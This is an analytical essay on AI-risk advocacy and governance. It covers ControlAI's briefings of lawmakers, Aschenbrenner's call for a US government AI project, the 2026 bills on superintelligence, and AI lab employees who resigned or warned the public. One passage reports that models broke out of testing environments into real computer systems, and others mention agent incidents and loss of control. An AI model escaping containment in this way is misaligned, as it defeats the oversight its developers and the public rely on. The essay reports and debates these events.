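By February 2026 ControlAI had, by its own count, briefed more than 150 British lawmakers and won public support for its campaign from 112. *Superintelligent AI*, on the group's website, lists more than 400 lawmakers briefed in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany as of August 2026, with over 125 supporters in Britain and over 30 in Canada.

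Gabriel Alfour, a co-founder of Conjecture who also originated ControlAI's plan, defended it in an essay in February 2026. He divided advocacy into getting people's attention, informing them, persuading them, and helping them act. He argued that most AI policy organisations act as if persuasion were the hard part, and so worry about looking respectable. He had found persuasion the easiest, because lawmakers don't want to die and most of those he met had never heard of superintelligence or its danger. Alfour wrote that many experts had been wrong when they told ControlAI, before the campaign began, that politicians could not hear about extinction or binding regulation. Some had also warned of "downside risks" and recommended raising current issues instead.

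He went further and accused the AI safety community of a decade of avoidance. He argued that worried people could always find something to do other than telling the public and politicians about the risk of extinction, such as taking a safety job at an AI company, testing models for an evaluation organisation, or joining a think tank that seldom mentioned the subject. He called this tendency "the Spectre", and in his view it had given the companies a ten-year head start.

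One reader who checked the signatures was unimpressed. By their count, only 35 of the 112 signatories were members of the House of Commons, about 5% of its 650 seats. The reader looked up five of the 35 and found that one, Ben Lake, had given a speech on superintelligence. For the other four, the reader found either nothing or remarks on matters such as deepfakes and the effect of data centres on the climate. Another motion that month had attracted 33 members, which suggested to the reader that quite a few members dislike AI in general and that collecting their signatures isn't very hard.

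Alfour replied that the campaign had also led to two debates in the House of Lords in January 2026, one of them about a possible international moratorium. The reader answered that the Lords has limited power and debates several subjects every working day, and that better evidence would be legislators who had made AI takeover one of their main issues. The reader doubted that there were any in the Commons. Someone else argued that attention and information may be enough to get legislators to sign a vague statement, but that they would have to be persuaded of much more to pass a law that stops companies making a lot of money. The head of a French group that does similar work, however, found the numbers impressive, and one supporter who had considered the plan a long shot now thought its chances were better.

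If experts did say that British politicians would refuse to listen to talk of extinction, the signatures are good evidence that they were mistaken. It is harder to say whether ControlAI's method works better than the alternatives, since lawmakers who accept a meeting are probably more sympathetic than those who don't, and nobody has measured what the same money would have achieved elsewhere. Lake's speech also complicates the attack on technical work. According to the reader who found the speech, Lake relied heavily on experiments by Apollo Research, whose work testing AI models for dangerous behaviour is, according to Alfour, one of the comfortable alternatives to talking to politicians.

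Briefing lawmakers did not work equally well everywhere at first. One advocate who met with congressional staff in Washington reported that proposing a ban or pause on superintelligence research tended to produce "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting". Asked what might change this, the advocate guessed it would take protests on the scale of those against the Vietnam War.

ControlAI resembles a unilateralist in one respect, because it went ahead despite warnings from more cautious peers. But each legislator was free to ignore it, and legislators have a better claim to decide such questions for the public than the experts who wanted to keep the subject from them. The earlier dispute about who belongs in the vote therefore somewhat favours ControlAI.

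### Quiet work and the risk of backfiring

Muehlhauser has argued for less conspicuous methods. He wrote that most of the concrete progress on worst-case risks came from dozens of people working for years, mainly behind the scenes. His examples, which he qualified with "arguably", were the network of government AI safety institutes, the European Union's draft code of practice, AI companies' safety policies, and export controls on chips. He added that many of those people had taken up the work after reading public arguments about AI risk years earlier.

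He thought that campaigners who believe superintelligence would kill everyone should say so "loudly and repeatedly", because the main obstacle to serious action was a lack of political will. But he doubted how far argument could go while the evidence was unclear and AI failures had killed few people. On this view, experts are needed to draft a rule and campaigners are needed to build the political will to pass it. Orpheus saw the need for a draft when staffers kept asking whether he had a bill to show them and he didn't.

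Another worry is that advocates could win the wrong law. *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* describes how this could happen. Suppose that people who fear extinction expect to sound foolish, so they campaign about something else, such as chatbots that can be tricked into helping with biological weapons. Legislators pass a law against it. Companies spend heavily on solving that problem, then continue training more capable systems in compliance with the law. The advocates then have to explain that they were really worried about extinction all along. Some legislators may feel deceived, and others will have promised the public the economic benefits of AI once the first problem was fixed, so a second law is harder to pass.

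The essay also repeats the older fear that governments told about a powerful technology will want it for themselves. Its author expected intelligence agencies to hear claims about capabilities ten times louder than claims about danger. Orpheus came to a similar view after more time in Washington. Looking back on his trip, he said the United States typically responds to any dangerous new technology by making sure to develop it first. He now advised advocates to stop spending time on showing that AI matters for national security, which officials already accepted, and to explain why AI is different, above all because a system might not do what its makers intend. In 2023 he had mentioned loss of control only as one item in a list of threats, and he later thought he should have stressed it more.

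One commenter defended imperfect laws as better than nothing if dangerous AI arrives gradually. The essay's author replied that people live in one particular world and should face it if survival there is difficult. The commenter answered that nobody knows which world it is, and gave an example with invented numbers, in which dangerous AI has an 80% chance of arriving gradually and a 20% chance of arriving suddenly. Modest regulation might work half the time in the gradual case and never in the sudden one, for a 40% chance overall. Holding out for a law aimed directly at preventing extinction might have a 5% chance in either case. This is a fair answer about uncertainty, but the calculation assumes that modest laws don't change the chances of passing stronger ones, which the essay had given reasons to doubt.

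Despite its title, the essay supports much of what ControlAI does. It recommends telling politicians the real reason for concern and treating them as adults who can understand it. That advice fits less well with ControlAI's earlier work, which included a campaign against deepfakes. One of Alfour's critics called that campaign misleading and suspected that its real purpose was to slow AI down. Alfour denied that the campaign had misled anyone.

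The author's views changed after conversations with people who worked on policy, and an edit to the essay directs readers to a comment explaining how. The author now thought it might be fine to use other risks to gain access to policymakers, provided one also discussed extinction. But the comment is more cautious than the essay about the dangers of contact. People in Washington had confirmed that some of the mishaps the author feared had happened. The author warned that a newcomer who approached policymakers "unilaterally", without coordinating with other groups, could ruin an effort that would otherwise have succeeded. The author recommended consulting experienced people and specialist lawyers first, and taking someone experienced to the meeting. The author also cautioned that introductions are a poor measure of success, which weakens one of the signs Orpheus had relied on. In a second edit,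 the author reports another change of mind, without giving its direction, and says that the essay no longer fully represents their views.

The best reason to coordinate before lobbying is that advocates share a reputation. If each of 20 inexperienced visitors has a 5% chance of badly damaging the standing of everyone who raises the subject, the chance that at least one does is 64%. The arithmetic is the same as for the unilateralist's curse, even though no visitor can change the law. This risk is a reason to train newcomers and tell other groups about one's plans, but not to wait for everyone to agree. Orpheus warned that efforts to coordinate can end in inaction because consensus never comes, which he thought favoured the leading companies.

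### American bills in late 2026

Staffers had once ended meetings over the proposal to ban superintelligent AI, but by September 2026 visitors no longer had to introduce the subject. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported on bills in both the United States and Britain that would impose a ban. On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar put forward another (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Their bill would make the ban permanent and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to Barrett (2026) in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

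Less sweeping measures had support in both parties. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. But a bill could still fail at many points, as Orpheus had learned in 2023. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

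The advocates' own explanation at the time suggests that these bills owed more to events than to any particular campaign. On 16 September a coalition that included the Future of Life Institute, Consumer Reports and CAIS's lobbying arm wrote to the Senate's leaders to ask for binding safety standards. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they argued that a summer of incidents involving AI agents, together with the accounts of several whistleblowers, demanded a strong response. Advocates choose the reasons they expect to work, so this doesn't prove what moved Congress, but it fits Muehlhauser's view that argument alone could go only so far until the evidence improved. Years of briefings may have helped legislators understand the incidents when they came, but it is hard to separate the two effects.

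The companies were briefing lawmakers too. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House, and feared that passing it would prevent stronger regulation later. This is the backfire argument again, applied to a developer. Anthropic's draft also bears out what the reader told Flynn in 2017, that others would write the proposals if careful advocates kept quiet.

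By 4 December there were three serious bills on frontier AI, none of which had become law, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with a system for evaluating advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Main sponsors | Who tests the models | Main requirement |
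|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet safety standards set by the government |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Schiff | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Representative Trahan | Independent organisations | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |

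Hashim and colleagues considered the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The government could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it forbid AI research done entirely by AI. Such a law would avoid the trap described in the backfire essay because it would cover the development of more dangerous systems as well as the faults of existing ones.

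They were encouraged that politicians' vague statements had turned into detailed bills within a few months, but they didn't credit any particular campaign. Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act had formal backers from both parties, and Celeste Maloy was the only Republican among them. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the act passed, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

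## One author's call for a government AI project: Situational Awareness, 2024

All three of those bills would leave private companies in charge of building AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) had predicted that this arrangement would not last. In *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays he put online in June 2024, he argued that the US government would be running the development of superintelligence by 2027 or 2028.

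Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people, until OpenAI fired him in April 2024. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, reports his explanation that he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document and that OpenAI regarded this as leaking sensitive information. He launched an investment fund focused on AGI alongside the essays.

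Critics often conflate the complaint that Aschenbrenner should not have published the essays with the complaint that the project they describe would be a reckless unilateral act by the United States. These need separate answers, because a person can properly argue for a reckless policy, or leak a dangerous secret in the hope of bringing about a treaty.

### From trend lines to a government project

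Aschenbrenner estimated that the computing power behind the leading models was growing about threefold a year, and that better algorithms were adding as much again. Together these trends multiply effective computing power by about ten each year, or 10,000 over four years. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, released four years later, to a bright secondary-school pupil. He thought another jump of that size, helped by turning chatbots into agents, made AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He then expected hundreds of millions of AGIs to take over AI research and make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less, which would produce superintelligence by 2030.

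*The Free World Must Prevail* argues that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate everyone else. It draws a comparison with the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed more than 3,000 tanks and lost 31. It argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons, and that a few months might be enough if progress were very fast.

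Aschenbrenner didn't think the United States could count on a lead over China. He argued that China could build power stations faster, make adequate chips, and steal the rest. In *Lock Down the Labs*, he pointed out that Google DeepMind, which probably had the best security of any AI company, rated its own security at level 0 on a scale where level 4 would give it a chance against the most capable states. Unless the companies improved their security, he expected them to leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months.

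In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner imagined a government project in which the leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily and work for the government much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin work for the Pentagon. Congress would find trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. He had a low opinion of government competence, but thought that no company could keep out Chinese spies and that superintelligence should not be under the "unilateral command of a random CEO".

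Aschenbrenner said that his main claim was "not normative, but descriptive", and in *V. Parting Thoughts* he described the series as the single most likely scenario for the decade. But he also wrote that the government project was the only sane option, that starting it earlier would be better, that America must lead, and that an indefinite pause was "clearly not the way". Those are recommendations, and the project's inevitability would not justify them. He partly conceded this when he wrote that the project was inevitable but would not inevitably be good.

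### Whether he should have published

Aschenbrenner believed that perhaps a few hundred people understood what was coming. Any of them could have written the essays, and nobody could have withdrawn them once published, so publication outwardly resembles a unilateralist situation. If 300 people independently judge whether to publish something whose true value is V* = −2, the chance that at least one of them wrongly publishes it is 99.9%. The appearance of such an essay is therefore almost no evidence that publishing it was a good idea.

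It is much less clear that the others were holding back. Aschenbrenner reported that his friends in San Francisco were mostly surprised by the idea of a government project because they had never considered it, so their silence isn't evidence against publishing. Samuel Hammond had already called for a Manhattan Project for AI safety in a May 2023 *Politico* article, which any official could read (cited in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). Aschenbrenner also thanked many friends for comments on drafts, but this doesn't show whether any of them advised against publication.

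One reader's biggest objection was that publishing the essays on the open internet was very dangerous if Aschenbrenner was right about the race. The reader saw no good reason to expect them to have more effect in Washington than in Beijing, and thought the Chinese government might act on them more quickly and competently.

One of Aschenbrenner's own historical examples complicates his argument. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard pressed Enrico Fermi to keep quiet about a measurement suggesting that graphite would work in a nuclear reactor, and Fermi reluctantly agreed. A German physicist got the same measurement wrong, had no published figure to check it against, and steered his country's project towards heavy water. Aschenbrenner thought this mistake had doomed the German bomb.

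He wrote that his essays rested on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip, and they contained nothing like Fermi's measurement. But they could give a rival a reason to pay attention. He thought China's leaders had probably not yet grasped what AGI would mean, and he called this the "saving grace" of the security problem. By his own account, China's inattention was valuable, and the essays put some of it at risk. His best defence is that he expected China to notice anyway, once companies were worth $10 trillion and were building trillion-dollar data centres. But Washington would notice the same things, so if this defence holds, the essays were less useful as well as less dangerous.

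A forecast of a race can also help to start one. A different reader compared Aschenbrenner to a mapmaker who marks a town where there is none. If buyers and sellers both travel there because of the map, a town appears. Katja Grace's game, which uses invented numbers, shows how small a change in expectations might be enough to start a race. When the chance of disaster is 50%, both players are better off if neither builds. But if a player thinks the rival will build with probability *p*, the expected payoff is −1 − 5*p* from building and −10*p* from holding back, so building is the better choice whenever *p* is above 20%. A forecaster who raises each side's estimate of *p* from 10% to 30% therefore makes building the better choice for both, without telling either of them anything new about AI.

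The reply is that a society decides such questions through public argument. Axios (2024), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, warned that the essays relied heavily on speculation, but considered them a useful synthesis of high-level conversations in Silicon Valley. People outside those conversations could now read and attack the argument, and many did. If Aschenbrenner had sent the essays privately to the National Security Council, he would have run much the same risk of starting a race, and his critics could not have answered him. He also asked for more openness than the Manhattan Project had allowed. Its managers hid it from Congress and even from the vice president. He thought the country should not repeat this, and suggested that the Senate confirm the new project's senior officials.

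I find no contradiction between accepting this reply and thinking the essays did harm.

The public deliberates better when it hears the opposing case, and Aschenbrenner gave that case very little space. He dismissed a safety treaty as "fanciful" and divided the world into the few hundred people who understood and everyone else. Other writers can correct these faults in his argument, and calling them unilateralist adds nothing.

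Aschenbrenner's fund is another good reason to check his reasoning. He announced the series in an investor's terms, writing, "Virtually nobody is pricing in what's coming in AI". Lawfare, a site about law and national security, argued that such large claims deserve intense scrutiny when their author has a financial incentive to increase the hype.

On the whole, Situational Awareness is a poor example of unilateralist action. Aschenbrenner could draw attention to the idea of a government project, which was already in print, but he could not create one. The worry that he made a race more likely is more serious, but it would be just as serious if many others had signed the essays.

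### Whether a government's decision is collective

Aschenbrenner presented his proposed government project as the remedy for unilateral power. He argued that courts, elections and the military's chain of command have long restrained the American government, whereas the special governance arrangements of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested". This is a strong point for Americans, who can vote out a president but not an AI company's chief executive.

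National control does less for everybody else because it still leaves a unilateralist situation among nations, as Bostrom and colleagues warned. Suppose two countries each have four companies able to take a step towards superintelligence, the step's true value is V* = −1, and companies and governments are equally fallible.

| Who decides | Chance that the harmful step happens |
|---|---|
| Each of the eight companies for itself | 74.9% |
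| One government for its four companies, and the other four for themselves | 57.8% |
| Each government for its own companies | 29.2% |
| A single international body | 15.9% |
| Both governments, each with a veto | 2.5% |

The second row shows an American project on its own. It removes three of the eight deciders. This lowers the risk, but the harmful step still happens more often than not. If China also starts a project, the risk falls much further, provided that each government judges as calmly as a company would.

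A race makes that unlikely. If fear of losing adds 0.5 to each government's estimate, the chance in the third row rises from 29.2% to 52.2%. If it adds 1, the chance is 75%, and the two governments are as dangerous as the eight companies they replaced. Aschenbrenner would object that the fear is not an error, because a Chinese victory would be a disaster, and that the value of a step depends on who takes it. This is a fair objection to the model, but a Chinese official could say the same about an American victory.

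*Situational Awareness* proposed that the United States work in a close alliance with Britain, Japan, South Korea and the NATO countries instead of entirely alone. The model was the Quebec Agreement, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against third parties without each other's consent. Allies with a real veto could stop some American mistakes, though close allies who share intelligence would also make many of the same ones.

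Other countries, including China, would be offered a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference if they gave up their own superintelligence projects and accepted safety rules. But Situational Awareness proposes making this offer to China once it is clear that the United States will win, when the Chinese would know "their only option is to come to the table". Refusing would be pointless by then, so China's consent would mean little. Judged by whether the people affected had a say, the project would be collective for Americans, partly collective for their allies, and unilateral for most of humanity.

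### The securitisation critique

One critic argued that the essays were dangerous because of the kind of threat they described. The critic drew on securitisation theory, from international relations, which holds that no issue is a security matter by nature. An issue becomes one when somebody with authority declares that it threatens the survival of something and an audience accepts that extraordinary measures are justified. For example, nobody expects a country to bomb a power station across its border because the air pollution kills ten of its people a year, but many people would expect it to bomb the same place if a missile launched from there killed five.

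The critic applied the work of Nathan Sears, a political scientist who studied ten attempts to treat something as a threat to all humanity, from atomic energy in the 1940s to the loss of biodiversity. Sears found that these attempts tended to fail when the great powers came to see the issue as a matter of national survival instead. Efforts on the ozone hole and biological weapons were among the partial successes. By the critic's count, Aschenbrenner used the phrase "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times, and he presented China, more than superintelligence itself, as the threat.

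Word counts are weak evidence, and Sears's cases don't establish that national framing caused the failure to cooperate, since a bitter rivalry could produce both. The critic's more specific argument is stronger. Aschenbrenner wanted a lead of about two years so that the United States could "cash in" part of it, for instance by taking six extra months to make a system safe. The critic doubted that officials who had come to see AI as a matter of survival would ever feel far enough ahead to do this. During the Cold War, American officials believed in a "missile gap" that did not exist, and the Manhattan Project carried on after the German threat had gone, as Rotblat discovered. Securitisation might therefore help the United States gain a lead but make officials unwilling to use any of it for safety.

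Aschenbrenner argued against a treaty on the grounds that a country could easily break it. The arms control agreements of the 1980s were stable, he wrote, because each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so a country that secretly built more would gain little. An agreement to have no superintelligence would be more like an agreement to have no nuclear weapons, under which the first country to cheat could overpower the rest. If a lead of a few months is decisive, the temptation to cheat would be too great.

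The critic started from the same premise, that superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, but argued that a nuclear power would then have a motive to attack first if it saw a rival approaching superintelligence. A race might therefore end in war before anyone won. Aschenbrenner acknowledged in a note that there would be a big incentive to disable an enemy's computing clusters. Knowing this, both countries might prefer an agreement that neither builds superintelligence, particularly while neither has it. Talks on international control of atomic weapons failed after 1945 partly because the Soviet Union would not renounce the bomb while only the United States had it. The two writers disagree mainly about whether each country could detect cheating early enough to respond, and neither settled that question.

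### A national project or an agreed halt

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher of MIRI compared a national project with the alternatives. They based their picture of the project partly on Aschenbrenner's and described it as an attempt by the United States to "establish unilateral control over global AI development". In their "light-touch" scenario, private companies continue with little regulation, and under "threat of sabotage", countries slow one another down by threatening to wreck each other's AI projects. "Lock-in" means a lasting bad outcome, such as a stable global dictatorship.

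| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

On these ratings, the national project does better than the light-touch scenario only on misuse, because a government can keep dangerous models from terrorists. To succeed, the project would also have to keep its lead, avoid war, build systems that stay under control, turn its technical advantage into a decisive one, and not become a tyranny. For several of these, failure could be catastrophic.

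The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgments of how dangerous each scenario would be if it came about, and both already preferred a halt. They list "difficult to implement" among the drawbacks of a halt, which was Aschenbrenner's whole objection. He could accept every rating in the table and still reply that a halt is not achievable. Barnett and Scher's answer is to build an "off switch" first, meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor advanced chips and stop dangerous work if governments later decide to. A government could support this more modest step while still undecided about whether a halt will ever be necessary.

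A national project could include some of the same caution. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a US government project and recommends that it keep checking whether it is on track to control systems more intelligent than people, and that it stay able to abandon rapid development if the evidence suggests it is not. These rules are sensible, but they face the problem that the securitisation critic raised. Officials whose job was to win would decide whether to stop, so they might not follow the rules.

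Rendall and his co-authors answered Aschenbrenner by name in October 2026. They argued that the United States might lose a race, that the race might cause a war, and that humanity might lose control of the winner's AI. They invoked the unilateralist's curse for the third danger. They accepted that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent but pointed out that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home. They also doubted that Washington would use a lead as Aschenbrenner hoped, because the Trump administration had shown so little concern for whether superintelligence would be properly aligned.

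Rendall and colleagues also note a beneficial reverse of the curse, in which one state shares its safety methods and others benefit regardless of what the rest decide. If sharing a method is worth V* = +1 and either of two states can do it, the chance that both wrongly withhold it is only 2.5%. A single state can therefore do some good without waiting for a treaty. The gain depends on rivals adopting the method, and on the method not helping them build more powerful systems sooner.

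### What Washington did next

The first official proposal came within months, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 report recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The commission advises Congress and can only make recommendations. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) cited that recommendation among growing calls for government involvement, and judged that China had almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories.

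The government adopted the language of a race more readily than the measures that would go with one. The White House called its 2025 policy *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, and President Trump declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But the administration repeatedly loosened export controls on advanced chips and allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues took this as a sign that the United States was not consistently racing, and in October 2026 they still saw nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They also did not think China was obviously trying to reach superintelligence first.

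*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his predictions, found that by May 2026 there was substantial support for his predictions about technology and infrastructure, while the political changes he proposed had mostly not happened or had gone into reverse. This is roughly what one would expect if computing trends are easier to extrapolate than government behaviour. *An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable* had questioned the political forecast on other grounds, arguing that the original Manhattan Project was a poor guide to how governments handle most military technologies. For instance, if advanced chipmaking is the step China would find hardest to copy, the United States could guard it without taking over the laboratories.

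His deadline has not passed, however. He expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027 and the project to be under way by 2028 at the latest. According to a September 2026 headline in *The New York Times*, Washington "stirs, but mostly slumbers". The bills before Congress that December would give the government far more power to regulate AI companies, but would not create the project he called for.

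The evidence that Aschenbrenner influenced any of this is thin. The commission made its recommendation after his essays, but also after Hammond's article, and technology companies had their own reasons to warn of a Chinese threat. Rendall and colleagues attribute much of the lobbying behind the race narrative to that industry. The essays did shape the debate among researchers, who were still responding to them more than two years later. They may also have helped spread the idea of a race in Washington, but officials adopted that idea without the security measures that Aschenbrenner had considered most urgent.

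## Employees who take warnings outside their company

Unlike Aschenbrenner, who based his essays on public information and gossip, the American military analyst Daniel Ellsberg disclosed secrets. In 1971 he gave *The New York Times* most of the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War which showed that several US administrations had misled the public. Bostrom and colleagues treat him as a hard case in their 2013 working paper. Most people cleared to read the papers presumably thought that leaking them would not serve the common good. If Ellsberg had followed the result of an imagined vote among those people, he would have kept the papers secret.

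The people most likely to approve of Ellsberg's leak, such as American voters and foreign opponents of the war, did not have the papers. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that he might have won a vote that included them, so how we judge him depends on who should get a vote. But he could only guess how the public would have voted, and someone willing to go to prison for a disclosure will tend to guess that the public would support it.

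Two facts missing from the working paper make Ellsberg look less like a unilateralist. Before he approached the press, he tried a formal channel by taking the papers to members of the Senate, including the chairman of its foreign relations committee, who would not release them. He also limited the harm his disclosure could do by keeping back four volumes about peace negotiations, because publishing them might have disrupted the talks.

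### The "right to warn" letter of 2024

On 4 June 2024 thirteen people published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind; six of the thirteen signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because those laws deal mainly with illegal conduct and many of the risks that worried them were still unregulated.

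The previous month, Jan Leike had resigned as OpenAI's head of alignment and complained that the company put "shiny products" ahead of safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). Journalists then discovered that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the thirteen, had refused, expecting this to cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI apologised and said it would not enforce the agreements. That August, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying teams increasingly influenced what was fit to publish.

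The letter asked AI companies to make four commitments:

- They would not forbid or punish criticism about risks.
- They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- They would let staff raise such concerns in public, provided that trade secrets stayed protected.
- They would not retaliate against anyone who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

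The last commitment would excuse some leaks, but only as a last resort. The signatories accepted that staff should first try an adequate anonymous process once one existed. OpenAI agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and said it already had an anonymous hotline. That would not have satisfied the signatories, who wanted concerns to reach people the company did not employ.

### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

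On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, and accused both of "gambling with our lives". Within five days the posts had 169 million views, 28 times as many as Leike's resignation had drawn, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

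Coxon revealed very little that was new. In TIME's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, he said that no single breakthrough had made him leave. He had concluded that progress was speeding up and was not under control. He told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he feared that pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners. Axios still described him as one of several people warning about what they had seen of AI's peak capabilities, which suggests secret knowledge that he never claimed to have. Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that other people had said much the same before Coxon did.

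Recent events probably explain much of the attention. That summer, both companies had announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and got into real computer systems (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). Coxon also gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving two months before any would have vested, although he still owned shares in OpenAI.

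Two senior colleagues backed him and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He considered the risk from current models low, but The State of AI pointed out that most headlines omitted this. Samuel Marks, who runs another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that the more senior employees were, the more they worried. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported these statements alongside a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers asked for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development.

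Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. It had also argued for legally enforceable ways for competing developers to coordinate, which eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* described as broadly overlapping with what Coxon wanted. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

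Coxon and Amodei disagreed about whether someone worried about the technology should build it at all. In a later question-and-answer session, Coxon said that if the race was inevitable, people should not take part in it. He thought Anthropic's leaders had largely provoked the latest race towards self-improving AI because they believed it was coming anyway, and that they distrusted the American and Chinese governments too much to think negotiation was possible. Amodei told CNN that if Anthropic moved too slowly, the wrong people would end up controlling the technology. Both remarks appear in 凤凰网's *因“末日警告”走红 前研究员批评Anthropic* (2026), a Chinese report based partly on one by Business Insider.

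### David Robinson leaves OpenAI

David Robinson knew more than Coxon about how a company checks its models, having led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches in three and a half years at OpenAI. On 3 October 2026 he explained in *The Atlantic* why he had quit, writing that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next with too little room for care. He wanted the kind of rigour found in nuclear plants and did not think a missing rule was to blame, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). A week later he told NPR that the "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

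OpenAI answered that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to, according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026). This doesn't fully answer the complaint, because a company can add controls every month and still leave its staff too little time to use them well. But outsiders can't easily check a claim about culture. Robinson's job gives his word some weight, though it doesn't settle the matter.

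Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that several other people with safety or ethics roles had left OpenAI that summer, including its head of safety systems. People leave jobs for many reasons, so Robinson's explanation of his own departure is more informative than a count of departures.

### Resigning, giving an opinion, leaking and reporting

Employees who take a worry outside their company may be doing any of four things, though commentators call them all whistleblowers. Coxon and Robinson resigned and gave an opinion, while Hubinger and Marks gave theirs without resigning. Ellsberg disclosed confidential facts. An employee can also report to a regulator and say nothing in public.

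| Act | Can one employee settle the outcome? | Authority | Consultation | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resigning | No | Needs nobody's permission | Easy | Mostly |
| Giving an opinion | Rarely | Usually allowed, unless a contract forbids it | Easy | In part: the speaker can retract it, but people remember |
| Disclosing confidential facts | Yes | Usually breaks a contract and sometimes the law | Risky, since colleagues may report the plan | No |
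| Reporting to a regulator | No, the regulator decides | Lawful, and sometimes protected | Possible, at least with a lawyer | Mostly: the regulator can drop the case |

A resignation takes one person off a project, and the company can hire another. Suppose a project would stall only if ten of its twenty key researchers left, and stalling it would be harmful (V* = −1). If the researchers judge independently, at least one will wrongly want to stop the project 96.8% of the time, but at least ten will want to only about 0.04% of the time. Researchers who read the same posts do not judge independently, and Coxon urged others to demand different conditions. Even so, a walkout needs many people to agree, much like the vote that the principle of conformity recommends.

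Coxon told TIME that he had discussed his decision with "many" colleagues, who broadly agreed that the industry's course carried significant risks. He thought they stayed out of fatalism, a feeling that the race would happen whatever they did. If he was right, their reason for staying was not that leaving would do harm, so their example gave him little reason to stay. But some may have stayed because they thought the work was useful, which is a better reason than fatalism.

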